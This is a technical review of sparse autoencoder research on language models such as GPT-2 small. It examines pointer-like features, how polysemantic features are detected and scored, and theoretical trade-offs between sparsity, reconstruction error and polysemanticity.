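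Some features recur across tasks. In the TopK dictionary, the sets for sequence copying and word content, with five and nine features, had four in common. Their overlap was 0.40, the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two sets. The highest overlap between any two tasks was 0.36 in the Matryoshka dictionary and 0.13 in the ReLU dictionary.

Four shared features could be evidence of a common copying operation, but there are simpler explanations. Both tasks use lists of unrelated words, so a feature for that kind of text would be active in both. A feature active on almost any text would also pass the 90% test for every task. Ferrando and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding features that were active too often on random tokens. The removal experiment shows that the sets contribute to the answers, but not that they carry out copying, because a model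 may also need to recognise a prompt's format to answer it.

None of the features selected for the four tasks was in the city and country set of the same dictionary. In the ReLU dictionary, this is unlikely to be a coincidence. The city and country set contains about a fifth of all features in that dictionary, so a random selection as large as the pointer-like sets would share about 20 features with it.

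However, the two selection methods make overlap unlikely from the start. The city test swaps activations between prompts about different cities, so it tends to select features whose activations differ from city to city. The other method tends to select features that are active whatever the prompt contains. Hoang and colleagues limit their result to the selected features and don't conclude that the whole dictionary divides into two kinds.

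Their main experiment removes one feature at a time and records how the output changes. Let $z$ be the activations of all the features on prompt *c*, let *D* be the decoder, and let $e_j$ be a vector with a 1 for feature *j* and zeros elsewhere. The effect of removing feature *j* is

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi\big(D(z - z_j e_j)\big) - \phi\big(D(z)\big)$$

The function φ runs the remaining layers and returns a score for every word in the vocabulary. Both terms start from the dictionary's reconstruction rather than the model's original vector, so the dictionary's errors don't count as an effect of the feature. Removing the feature at layer 12 always subtracts the same direction, scaled by the feature's activation. Any other variation in the effect comes from the later layers.

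The next question is whether a feature has a similar effect on every prompt. Suppose that removing a copying feature lowers the score for "apple" by 2 in one prompt and the score for "car" by 2 in another. As vectors over these two words, the effects are (−2, 0) and (0, −2), which have a cosine similarity of 0. If a feature always lowered only the score for "France", its effects on any two prompts would have a cosine similarity of 1. With 50 different words to copy, the copying feature's effects would point in 50 different directions. Hoang and colleagues call this pattern diffuse, and distinguish it from effects that lie along one direction or within a few dimensions.

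Across the three dictionaries and four tasks, they selected 239 pointer-like features, counting a feature once for each task in which it appeared. Of these, 159 had effects that fitted none of the patterns well enough to classify. Of the other 80 features, 74 had diffuse or otherwise unresolved effects, three had effects along one direction, and three had effects within a few dimensions. Among the value-like features that they could classify, the diffuse or unresolved share was lower, at 63% in the ReLU dictionary, 38% in TopK and 46% in Matryoshka. Value-like features with a single consistent direction were still very rare, with 25 across all three dictionaries.

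We would expect this pattern if pointer-like features are markers, with each feature contributing a fixed direction that later layers turn into "apple" or "car" depending on the prompt. But a feature whose removal merely disturbs the output unpredictably would also have diffuse effects. A sharper test would compare the effects by role, checking whether removing the feature lowers the score of the correct word in each prompt. The drop in accuracy suggests that removing the sets as a whole does this, but it doesn't show that removing any single feature does.

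GPT-2 small would be a suitable model for testing whether a feature can stand for copying, because its layer 5 has well-studied heads that copy repeated text. A researcher could give it random sequences that repeat and select the features in Bloom's layer 6 dictionary that are active whatever the next word is. They could then exclude features that are also active on most ordinary text and remove the rest one at a time. If removing a feature consistently lowered the score of the word to be copied, but had little effect on text without repetition, the feature would be a marker for copying, whatever the word.

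## What shows that features are polysemantic?

To show that a feature is polysemantic, a researcher has to find at least two groups of inputs that reliably activate it and argue that no single concept covers them all. The inputs should come from the feature's whole activation range, because those that activate it most strongly may all belong to one group.

Some features only look polysemantic. One may represent a combination of concepts that occur together, such as "German scientist". Another may represent a single concept, but its inputs seem unrelated because nobody recognises what they share. For example, GPT-2 small has layer 5 features for whether a name came before or after "and", and these activate on sentences that have almost nothing else in common.

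### Why accurate reconstruction doesn't settle it

A dictionary can reconstruct every vector perfectly and still contain a polysemantic feature. Suppose two unrelated concepts never occur together and have the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). A feature with the direction (1, 0) can activate at 0.6 for both concepts, while a feature with the direction (0, 1) activates at 0.8 for the first concept and one with the direction (0, −1) activates at 0.8 for the second. These activations reconstruct both vectors with zero error.

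Claflin's AAAI paper *Feature Integration Spaces* (2026) argues that, in practice, sparse autoencoders rebuild activations accurately but consistently fail to eliminate polysemantic features. He suggests that a model's vectors represent how concepts combine as well as which concepts are present. A neuron that responds to "late" and "party" might then be computing something about the pair, such as "fashionable". If he is right, some triggers that look unrelated are connected by what the model computes from them, and the labeller has missed the connection.

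Claflin tested the idea on OpenLLaMA-3B. He trained a dictionary of 50,000 features together with a component that adds corrections based on combinations of features. This reduced the reconstruction error by 41.3%. In an earlier version trained in stages, a simple linear part supplied 95.5% of the correction. He acknowledges that a much larger dictionary might learn some of the same combinations.

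These results show that the ordinary dictionary left out some structure, but not that any particular feature has unrelated meanings, because Claflin measured errors in the reconstruction and the model's output, not the number of concepts per feature. He relies on earlier papers for the claim that polysemantic features persist. He still gives a useful warning against treating a low reconstruction error as evidence that features have one meaning each.

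### What top examples and broad labels can hide

The strongest examples can misrepresent what usually activates a feature, as the invented counts for the "Townsend" feature illustrated. They can also hide an unrelated meaning. If a feature is strongly active on Socrates and weakly active on Los Angeles, a page of top examples may show only Socrates, even if most of the feature's activations are on Los Angeles.

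Sampling activations at random avoids this problem but can still miss a rare trigger. If a second meaning accounts for a share *q* of the activations, the chance that *n* random examples all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

A sample of 20 examples has about a 12% chance of missing a meaning that accounts for 10% of a feature's activations, and about a 67% chance of missing one that accounts for 2%. Reducing the chance of missing the rarer meaning to below 5% takes 149 examples.

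A few odd examples at low activation aren't enough to show that a feature has a second meaning, because interference from other concepts can activate it weakly. The researcher should check whether the feature is active on most mentions of Los Angeles or only a few.

A broad label can hide a feature's second meaning even when the examples include it. If a feature activates on "Socrates" and "Los Angeles", the label "proper nouns" seems to fit every example. Measuring recall, the share of proper nouns that activate the feature, can show that the label is too broad. If the feature is inactive on "Plato" and "Chicago", its activation on "Socrates" and "Los Angeles" needs another explanation.

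Automatic scoring doesn't always catch labels that are too broad. Zhang and Wang (2026) recount in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that OpenAI researchers criticised an earlier scoring method because the label "stop" could score well for a feature that responds only to "don't stop" and "can't stop". The method rewarded a label for covering the feature's activations but penalised it too little for also covering other text. The problem is worse for narrow features, because a broad label covers much more text on which they are inactive.

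### How automatic labelling and scoring work

OpenAI introduced the most influential method in 2023, for neurons in GPT-2 XL. As Zhang and Wang describe it, the method has three steps:

1. **Write a label.** GPT-4 reads five passages of 64 tokens on which the neuron is most active. Each token comes with its activation, converted to a whole number from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
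2. **Predict activations.** GPT-4 receives the description and some new passages, without the activations, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token.
3. **Compare.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or higher. EleutherAI later developed a cheaper version for autoencoder features, in which the model only decides whether a passage activates the feature, or whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it. Labelling and scoring 1.5 million features this way costs about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. EleutherAI also found that labels were too narrow when based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly, so it draws examples from the whole activation range.

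Tests of this kind can miss polysemanticity when a feature rarely activates. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that activates on Socrates and on Los Angeles, but on only about 0.01% of tokens overall. In a random sample of 1,000 tokens, there is a 90% chance that the feature is never active. A model given the label "Socrates" can then predict "inactive" for every token and always be right, but so can a model given a completely wrong label. Features that are active on almost every token have the opposite problem, because a random sample contains almost no inactive examples.

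Adding active passages to the test fixes only part of this. If they are the strongest passages and all mention Socrates, the test never covers Los Angeles. If they are a random selection, the result depends on how common each trigger is:

| Label | Share of activations on Los Angeles | Active passages judged correctly | Inactive passages judged correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Socrates" | 10% | 90% | 100% | 95% |
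| "Socrates" | 50% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| "Socrates or Los Angeles" | Any | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A label that leaves out one of the two meanings still scores 95%. The last row shows a more basic problem, because a label that lists both meanings gets a perfect score. Zhang and Wang conclude that these scores measure whether someone can describe a feature's triggers, not how many concepts the triggers involve. A high score doesn't prove that a feature is monosemantic, and a low one may only mean that the labelling model missed the pattern.

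### Scoring the most dominant features

An average score over all features also gives a feature that accounts for very little activation the same weight as one that accounts for a lot. Zhang and Wang therefore group features by dominance, the share of a token's total activation that belongs to one feature:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

If three features are active on a token, with activations of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A feature's mean dominance is its average dominance over all tokens, including those where it is inactive.

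Activation is very unevenly distributed across features. In the median dictionary in the study, which covers several language models, the ten features that activate most often account for 7.8% of the activation on a token. In some dictionaries they account for more than 30%. The median for OpenAI's GPT-2 small dictionaries alone is 4.6%. If all 32,768 features in one of the narrower dictionaries had equal shares, ten of them would account for 0.03%.

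Dominance measures only the size of a feature's activations, so a dominant feature may have little effect on the model's predictions, although Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation. Dominance does matter when a researcher uses a dictionary to describe a vector, because mislabeling a dominant feature distorts a large part of the description.

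The Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) sorts a dictionary's features into four equal groups by mean dominance and samples 20 from each. For each feature, a language model, Mistral-7B, sees the 20 passages that activate it most strongly, without the activation values, and is told to label the feature in at most 15 words. The same model then uses the label to rank three new passages with high, medium and low activation. The feature's score is the share of 20 such rankings that are exactly right. Guessing would give about 17%.

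Zhang and Wang applied this test to more than 600 dictionaries and over 28,000 features. On average, the most dominant quarter scored 61.8% and the other features scored 64.1%. The gap is small but statistically clear, and 65.2% of dictionaries had a gap in this direction. The results for GPT-2 small are mixed:

| Dictionaries | Most dominant quarter | Second | Third | Least dominant quarter | Most dominant minus the rest |
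|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, trained by Zhang and Wang | 65.3% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.7% | +2.7 points |
| GPT-2 small, OpenAI's in Bloom's copy | 66.5% | 67.0% | 67.1% | 69.6% | −1.4 points |
| Pythia-160M, from a public benchmark | 61.3% | 65.9% | 66.9% | 69.9% | −6.3 points |

Dominant features were easier to interpret than the rest in the dictionaries that Zhang and Wang trained on the output of GPT-2's layer 6 MLP, but slightly harder in OpenAI's dictionaries. The OpenAI result needs caution because Zhang and Wang may have run those dictionaries without the TopK step, which allows at most 32 active features per token. They classify the dictionaries as standard ReLU ones and list several with between 193 and 1,492 active features. Without TopK, many features would have been active on text where they would normally be off.

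The overall gap remained when Zhang and Wang compared dominant features with others that activate about equally often. It also appeared in a set of six dictionaries with every combination of two labelling models and two judging models. Its average size ranged from 3 to 19 points across those combinations, so it depends heavily on which models do the labelling and judging.

### Does a low score mean several meanings?

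A feature can score badly on this test without having a second meaning. A label such as "France" may be exactly right without explaining why the feature is more active on one mention of France than on another. One dominant feature scored zero with a label about XML tags and their attributes, although XML markup is a fairly coherent concept. If all three passages in a question contain XML, such a label does little to help rank them.

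Two of the checks also suggest that dominant features score lower because their strength is hard to predict. In two dictionaries, Zhang and Wang found that dominant features scored about 12 and 10 points lower than the rest, but the gap disappeared on a simpler test that only required telling active examples from inactive ones. They also allowed labels of up to 60 words on 28 dictionaries. If the short labels had left out some of the dominant features' meanings, longer labels should have helped those features most. Scores rose slightly overall, but the gap stayed between 4 and 5 points. The second check isn't conclusive, because the labelling model was still given only the 20 strongest passages and couldn't have listed a meaning found only in weaker ones.

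A feature with two meanings can also score well. If it activates strongly on Socrates and weakly on Los Angeles, a typical question contains two passages about Socrates and one about Los Angeles. A judge given the label "Socrates" will correctly rank the Los Angeles passage last.

The test also leaves out most entity-specific features, so its scores describe fairly common features. Zhang and Wang typically used 1,600 passages of 16 tokens to choose features, and kept only those active in at least 80 passages. At its usual rate, the France feature from layer 7 would be active on about nine of these 25,600 tokens, and the "Abe" feature on about one. Even the feature for Socrates and Los Angeles, active on about three, would be too rare for the test.

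Zhang and Wang's best evidence that a single feature can have unrelated meanings comes from artificial data. They generated vectors from 128 known concepts, trained 105 dictionaries on them, and compared each feature's activation with three kinds of pattern: the presence of one concept, of both concepts in a pair, and of either concept in a pair. The table gives the average correlation between features and their best match of each kind.

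| Features | One concept | Both of two concepts | Either of two concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most dominant quarter | 0.447 | 0.143 | 0.616 |
| All others | 0.273 | 0.067 | 0.363 |

A composite feature, such as one that activates only on both "German" and "scientist", would match the "both" pattern best, while a polysemantic feature, such as one that activates on Socrates or Los Angeles, would match "either". On this measure, the features look polysemantic rather than composite, and the difference is largest among the dominant ones.

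A second test on artificial data checks whether a feature ever activates outside its best-matching concept. Let *r* be the share of a feature's activations on which the concept is present, and *p* the share of all inputs on which it is present. The score is

$$\frac{r-p}{1-p}$$

A feature scores 1 if it activates only when its best-matching concept is present, even if it covers just part of that concept, and about 0 if it activates independently of the concept. Across 210 dictionaries, the average was about 0.09 for dominant features and 0.11 for the others. These low scores mean that even the less dominant features usually activated on inputs without their best-matching concept. The experiments show that sparse autoencoders can produce polysemantic features, but not how many a GPT-2 dictionary contains, because real text is structured differently from the experiments' data.

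Zhang and Wang also found that dominant features are more redundant. They counted two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median dictionary, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many redundant connections per feature as the average. GPT-2 small again gave mixed results. In its widest standard dictionaries, about 97% of the redundant pairs with both features in the same quarter were in the most dominant quarter. For one size of another design, JumpReLU, the share was below 1%, possibly because many of the pairs involved dead features.

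Redundant features needn't be polysemantic. In Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one feature that activates on "they" and another that activates on "he" and "she", with a cosine of 0.759 between their directions. Each has a clear meaning, and the dictionary divides pronouns between them. A researcher who looks at only one would think the concept is narrower than it is, but would not have missed a second meaning of that feature.

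### Words with several meanings

Researchers can test for polysemanticity without labels by using ambiguous words. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the other half. For example, "space" means outer space in a sentence about astronauts and a gap in a sentence about someone's teeth. Every test word is a single token in GPT-2, so differences in spelling can't distinguish the two uses.

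For each pair, Minegishi and colleagues found the most active feature at the ambiguous word in each sentence. Ideally, it would be the same feature when the meaning is the same and a different one when the meaning differs. They tested one of Bloom's public dictionaries for GPT-2 small, at layer 4. The rates they report correspond to roughly these counts:

| | Same strongest feature | Different strongest feature |
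|---|---|---|
| Same meaning (556 pairs) | 523 | 33 |
| Different meanings (556 pairs) | 345 | 211 |

The strongest feature matched in 94% of pairs with the same meaning, but also in 62% of pairs with different meanings. Overall, the dictionary gave the ideal result in 66% of pairs. A dictionary whose strongest feature was always the same would score 50%, and public dictionaries for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B scored only 51% and 52%.

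The simplest explanation for the 345 pairs in the lower left, which look like evidence of polysemantic features, is that many of these features represent the word itself. Whether that makes them polysemantic depends on whether the word counts as one concept, as with the "key" feature at layer 8. This explanation fits layer 4, which is still fairly early, because features for particular words are most common near the input.

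GPT-2 may also not have separated the meanings by then. When Minegishi and colleagues trained their own dictionaries at every layer, different meanings of a word were more likely to have different strongest features from about layer 6 onward. At layer 4, this happened more often in a dictionary for the attention output than in those for the MLP output or the residual stream. This makes sense because the meaning of "space" depends on earlier words, and only attention heads can bring in information from those words.

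Minegishi and colleagues point out that the test uses only one feature per sentence. At "space", the same feature might be strongest in both sentences and represent the word itself, while a weaker feature represents astronomy in only one of them. The dictionary would then distinguish the meanings, but the test would count the pair as a failure. They suggest comparing the full set of active features instead.

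Even when two uses of a word have different strongest features, those features may not represent the word's meanings. One pair of sentences uses "ball" for a dance and for the object in a game. In the dance sentence, the tokens that the strongest feature promotes most include "oons", "istics", "antine" and "park". Minegishi and colleagues associate "park" with a social gathering, but these tokens complete "balloons", "ballistics", "Ballantine" and "ballpark". The feature seems to represent the letters "ball" at the start of a longer word rather than a formal dance.

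The comparison of training methods, which ranks standard ReLU dictionaries above JumpReLU and TopK ones, also calls for caution. The ranking uses the F1 score. A dictionary that always had the same strongest feature would get 0.67. At layer 4, the ReLU dictionary scored 0.76, the best JumpReLU version in the detailed results scored 0.67, and the TopK ones scored between 0.62 and 0.65. That JumpReLU dictionary had the same strongest feature in 99.5% of pairs with the same meaning, and about equally often when the meanings differed. A feature that is very active on almost any text would produce this result, whether or not the rest of the dictionary distinguishes meanings. The dictionaries were also much less sparse than the public ones. The ReLU version had 531 active features on average, for a vector of 768 numbers.

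The test can't detect the clearest kind of polysemanticity, where a feature responds to unrelated inputs such as citations and Korean text, because each question concerns two uses of one word.

### Coherence among the inputs

Another way to avoid labels is to ask whether the inputs that activate a feature have other features in common. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, call their version the Tversky Monosemanticity Score. For each input *n*, they record the set $B_n$ of features that are more active than their average in training. The similarity of two inputs is the number of features they share, divided by the number of distinct features active on either:

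$$J(m,n) = \frac{|B_m \cap B_n|}{|B_m \cup B_n|}$$

A feature's score is the average similarity between two inputs that activate it, taken over up to 1,000 random pairs. For example, pictures that activate a feature for bird wings will often activate features for beaks and feathers too, so their similarity should be high. A feature for two unrelated things should have a lower score, because inputs for one thing share little with inputs for the other besides the feature itself.

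Filus and Pokuciński tested the score on three models that process images, DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2, but not on GPT-2 or any other text-only model. For each high-scoring feature, the images that activated it most strongly looked similar. One low-scoring feature responded to islands and musical instruments, and another to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. Both low-scoring features seem to have unrelated meanings, although the researchers judged them from only a few images each.

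They compared their score with an older one that uses a separate model to measure how similar the images are. If that model places all images close together, the older score makes every feature look coherent. Two random images have an average cosine similarity of 0.52 in CLIP, compared with 0.07 in DINOv3, and the older score is consistently higher when it uses CLIP. The two scores agreed best on DINOv3, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 dictionaries. The new score doesn't need a separate model, but it depends on the other features in the same dictionary. If those are polysemantic too, two unrelated inputs can share features and look more similar than they are.

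Such scores still need to be tested on cases where the number of meanings is known, but simple arithmetic suggests that they could easily miss a rare second meaning. Suppose two passages about Socrates have a similarity of 0.6, as do two about Los Angeles, but a passage about Socrates and one about Los Angeles have a similarity of only 0.2. If the feature responds to both topics equally often, half of all pairs are mixed, and the score, which is the average similarity, is 0.4. If Los Angeles accounts for only one activation in ten, 18% of pairs are mixed and the score is 0.53, close to the 0.6 that a feature for Socrates alone would get.

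The other weakness is that a feature may score low only because it is general. GPT-2 small's layer 3 features for repeated tokens activate in any text where a token occurs twice. If pairs of such passages have an average similarity of 0.2, such a feature scores 0.2, lower than the feature with two meanings. Composite and entity-specific features would score well because their inputs resemble one another. The score can help separate composites from features with unrelated triggers, but it would rank a dictionary of narrow features above one with more general features.

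The individual similarities contain information that the average loses. For a feature with two unrelated triggers, the inputs should fall into two clusters, with high similarity within each and low similarity between them. Almost all pairs of inputs should have low similarity for a general feature and high similarity for a narrow one. Bloom's dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small has about 65 active features per token, which may be enough to make such clusters visible.

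Two clusters still wouldn't prove that a feature has two meanings, because one concept can occur in very different settings. The "key" feature, number 17,491 in that dictionary, would probably have one cluster for door keys and another for encryption keys. A researcher could replace "key" with a related word in each setting, such as "lock" in sentences about doors and "password" in sentences about encryption. If the feature became inactive in both, it would represent the word "key". If it stayed active in both, it would respond to doors and to encryption separately, which would be good evidence that it is polysemantic.

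## Why do features stay polysemantic after training?

A feature can keep two meanings because training failed to find a better dictionary, or because no better dictionary exists within the limits on sparsity and size. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) argue for the second explanation in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. They say that when only a few features can be active at once, a polysemantic feature is often the most accurate way to reconstruct vectors in which the same concepts keep occurring together.

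### Rate, distortion and polysemanticity

They describe a dictionary with three numbers. The rate *R* is the average number of active features, or L0. The distortion *D* is the average squared reconstruction error. The third number, *P*, measures how far the features' directions are from those of the true concepts:

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1-\max_{\ell}\,\cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\Big)$$

Here *m* is the number of features, $d_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, and $v_\ell$ is the direction of concept *ℓ*. A feature that points exactly along one concept contributes 0 to the average. A feature midway between two perpendicular concepts has a squared cosine of ½ with each, so it contributes ½. An equal mixture of *k* such concepts contributes 1 − 1/*k*. Researchers can calculate *P* only for artificial data, because GPT-2's true concept directions are unknown.

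The central quantity is the lowest rate that any dictionary can reach while keeping distortion and polysemanticity within chosen limits:

$$R^*(D_0, P_0) = \min\{R : D \le D_0,\ P \le P_0\}$$

Mencattini and colleagues prove that lowering the limit on *P* never reduces this rate or the lowest distortion available at a given rate. This monotonicity theorem holds without any assumptions about the concepts, because a stricter limit only removes candidate dictionaries, and the best one left can't be better than the best in the original set.

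The proof doesn't use the definition of *P*, so the theorem would also hold for an irrelevant property, such as the share of features that promote words beginning with Q. The theorem also allows for cleaner features without any trade-off. Mencattini and colleagues need a more specific model to show that there is a trade-off and how large it is.

In that model, concept directions are perpendicular and have length one, each concept is either fully present or absent, and features can only add whole concepts. For a monosemantic dictionary that never adds an absent concept or the same concept twice, rate and distortion then have a fixed sum:

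$$D + R = \text{average number of concepts present}$$

Each concept on a token either has an active feature, which adds one to the rate, or is missing from the reconstruction, which adds one to the squared error. A monosemantic dictionary can therefore reduce its error only by activating more features. A composite feature can do better because it reconstructs two concepts but adds only one to the rate.

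### Two concepts that often occur together

Suppose the concepts are "football" and "league", and the dictionary has two features but can activate only one per token. A pure dictionary has a feature for each concept, while a mixed dictionary has a feature for "football" and a joint feature that adds both concepts.

| Concepts present | Share of tokens | Error with the pure dictionary | Error with the mixed dictionary |
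|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3% | 1 | 0 |
| "Football" only | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| "League" only | 1% | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 92% | 0 | 0 |
| **Average error** | | **0.03** | **0.01** |

In general, if both concepts occur together with probability *q* and the second occurs alone with probability *b*, the pure dictionary has an error of *q* and the mixed one *b*, so mixing is better when *q* is greater than *b*. If the first and third percentages in the table were swapped, the pure dictionary would have the lower error, 0.01 compared with 0.03.

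The average number of concepts present is 0.11. The pure dictionary has a rate of 0.08 and a distortion of 0.03, which add up to 0.11, consistent with the identity. The mixed dictionary has a rate of 0.07 and a distortion of 0.01, which add up to only 0.08. A monosemantic dictionary would need a rate of at least 0.10 to match the mixed dictionary's distortion.

Mixing the two concepts works better here even though the dictionary has enough features for both, so the cause is the limit on how many features can be active. An L1 penalty also favours composite features, and a shortage of features can too. Mencattini and colleagues consider three concepts and two features that can both be active. They show that replacing a concept's own feature with one that joins it to a partner concept lowers the error exactly when the concept occurs with its partner more often than without it.

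Real features can have any direction and any activation, which removes the sharp threshold at *q* = *b*. Let the second feature point at an angle θ away from "league" towards "football". When both concepts are present, its squared error is 1 − sin 2θ, and when only "league" is present, it is sin²θ. The average error is lowest when

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2q}{b}$$

With the percentages in the table, the best angle is about 40 degrees, which is close to an equal mixture. If the two percentages are swapped, it is still about 17 degrees. Some mixing therefore lowers the error if the concepts ever occur together. This is consistent with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's proof that the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum when the cap is too low.

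It is less clear whether the cause is joint occurrence or correlation. Mencattini and colleagues argue that only the probability of two concepts occurring together matters, and that uncorrelated concepts can mix. In the football example, though, *q* can exceed *b* for independent concepts only if "football" appears on more than half of all tokens, and few concepts in ordinary text are that common.

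Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlation between one concept and four others from −0.5 to 0.5. The features for the other four included some of the first concept's direction when the correlation was positive, a negative amount of it when the correlation was negative, and none when there was no correlation. The probability that the concepts occur together can't by itself explain the negative amounts, because it is never below zero.

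The bias may explain the disagreement, since Mencattini and colleagues set it to zero. Suppose a dictionary has no feature for "league". Without a bias, its "football" feature lowers the error by including as much of "league" as usually accompanies football, even if the two concepts are independent. With a bias, the dictionary can add the usual amount of "league" to every reconstruction. The "football" feature then needs to include only the change in that amount when football is present, which is positive, negative or zero depending on the correlation. Dictionaries for GPT-2 generally have a bias, so correlation is probably the better guide to when their features mix.

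### "Both" and "either"

The joint feature in the example is a clean composite of two concepts and contributes ½ to *P*, but so does a feature with the same direction that responds to either concept alone. The two features may differ only in the encoder's bias. If the encoder adds the strengths of "football" and "league" and then subtracts 1.5, the feature is active only when both are present, whereas if it subtracts 0.5, either one is enough. Mencattini and colleagues apply *P* to the encoder's directions as well as the decoder's, but neither calculation includes the bias.

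*P* therefore measures how composite a dictionary's directions are, not whether its features have unrelated triggers. It also depends on which concepts count as the true ones. The Einstein feature in GPT-2 would score 0 if "Einstein" were on the list of true concepts. If the list contained only the six parts that Leask and colleagues found, and these were perpendicular and equally strong, the feature would score 5/6.

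Features that respond to either of two unrelated concepts need another explanation, because the two may never occur together. Suppose each concept is present on 1% of tokens, and the dictionary has only one feature left for both. If their directions are perpendicular, a feature midway between them has an average error of 0.01, the same as a feature for just one of them. If one concept were more common, a feature for that concept alone would have a lower error. Sharing a feature therefore doesn't reduce the error when the directions are perpendicular.

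If the directions have a cosine of 0.3, however, the shared feature has a lower average error than the pure feature (0.0070 versus 0.0091). Overlapping directions and a shortage of features are therefore enough to produce an "either" feature. Mencattini and colleagues' model rules this case out by assuming that concepts are perpendicular, so it explains composites much better than it explains features with unrelated triggers.

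*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a likely example from a Gemini embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, one feature responds to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise. These topics rarely occur together, but they share a word, so their directions may well overlap. A dictionary of 131,072 features has more specific features for them, including one for the franchise and one for the electrical device.

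### Do existing measures follow the trade-off?

Nobody can calculate *P* for a real model, so researchers use other measures of how clean a dictionary's features are. Mencattini and colleagues checked nine of them on dictionaries from SAEBench, a public benchmark. They mention GPT-2 as well as Gemma in their list of contributions, but report results only for Gemma.

They first looked for pairs in which one dictionary was at least as sparse and as accurate as the other, and better in at least one of those respects. They expected a good measure to rate that dictionary as no less polysemantic, and counted how often the order was reversed, which would be 50% of the time by guessing. They also calculated a rank correlation across all the dictionaries, where +1 is ideal. The table gives five of the nine measures.

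| Measure | What it tests | Pairs reversed, TopK | Rank correlation, TopK | Pairs reversed, ReLU | Rank correlation, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic interpretability | Whether a language model's label predicts when a feature is active | 89% | −0.68 | 99% | −0.63 |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes chosen knowledge | 76% | −0.54 | 79% | −0.43 |
| Absorption | How often a specific feature takes over from a first-letter feature | 48% | +0.18 | 77% | −0.23 |
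| Splitting | Whether one first letter needs several features | 44% | +0.21 | 41% | −0.11 |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few features are enough to detect a known concept | 35% | +0.19 | 71% | −0.30 |

None of the nine measures clearly passes. Sparse probing does best on the TopK dictionaries but fails on the ReLU ones. The score based on a language model takes the most compute, yet it has more reversed pairs than any simpler measure.

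This doesn't prove that the language-model score is wrong, because the theorem applies to the best dictionary within given limits, not to any two trained dictionaries. A badly trained dictionary can be less sparse, less accurate and more polysemantic than a good one. An accurate measure of interpretability would then be higher for the good dictionary, and the pair would count as "reversed". The theorem also holds for any measure, so it can't be used to tell good measures from bad ones. The 89% means that the language-model score was usually higher for the sparser and more accurate dictionary, which may be correct. One better reason to distrust such scores is that they can be high for a label that leaves out a second meaning.

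### When can a dictionary recover the true concepts?

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an autoencoder can recover every concept exactly if it has at least as many features as there are concepts, no two concept directions have a positive cosine similarity, and concepts are so rare that almost no token contains more than one. If the number of features equals the number of concepts, this solution is also unique.

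*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* shows that a correct dictionary and a perfect reconstruction don't guarantee correct activations. In one of its examples, three concepts have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third have exactly opposite directions, so they mostly cancel out and the model's vector is (0.5, 0.2). An autoencoder with the correct directions reconstructs this vector exactly, and *P* is 0, but its activations are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second concept's activation is a fifth of its true strength, and the third concept doesn't activate at all.

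Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same vector, so the model's later layers couldn't distinguish the two cases either. The ambiguity therefore doesn't really come from the autoencoder.

Cui and colleagues also claim that using the true directions as the autoencoder's weights gives the lowest error even when concepts occur together, if the directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. This appears to be wrong for three directions 120 degrees apart. When two of these concepts are present, each with strength one, those weights leave a squared error of 0.25. Making every weight 1% larger reduces this error to 0.24 and adds only 0.0004 to the error when a single concept is present. The result for very rare concepts doesn't depend on this claim.

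One proposed remedy is to give less weight in the loss to the more polysemantic dimensions of the model's vector. On Pythia-160M, a version of this method raised the automatic interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the layers. The gain is hard to interpret because that kind of score did worst in Mencattini and colleagues' check.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. Their theorem allows many concepts per token and a dictionary with fewer features than there are concepts. The dictionary still recovers the most common concepts approximately if three conditions hold:

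- The cap on active features matches the number of concepts present.
- Every concept sometimes occurs without each of the others.
- The concept is common enough compared with the total frequency of all the concepts that don't fit in the dictionary.

The third condition includes an unspecified constant, so nobody can use it to predict which concepts a GPT-2 dictionary will recover. Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on two large embedding models, not on GPT-2.

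The football example violates the first of these conditions because two concepts can be present but only one feature can be active. If two features can be active, the pure dictionary has no error, while the mixed one still fails on "league" alone. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising the rate or the distortion requires different training text. If the rate can rise, allowing more active features can also reduce it.

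There is some evidence that dictionary training on GPT-2 small has found a good solution to its objective. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that a dictionary must meet if no small change would lower its L1 loss. For instance, no feature should be active only when another feature is also active. Dorrell tested about 3,700 features from Bloom's layer 8 dictionary on the kind of web text used in training, and none of the 14 million pairs violated the conditions. A dictionary can meet these conditions without being the best one possible, so this is only weak evidence against poor training as the cause of polysemantic features.

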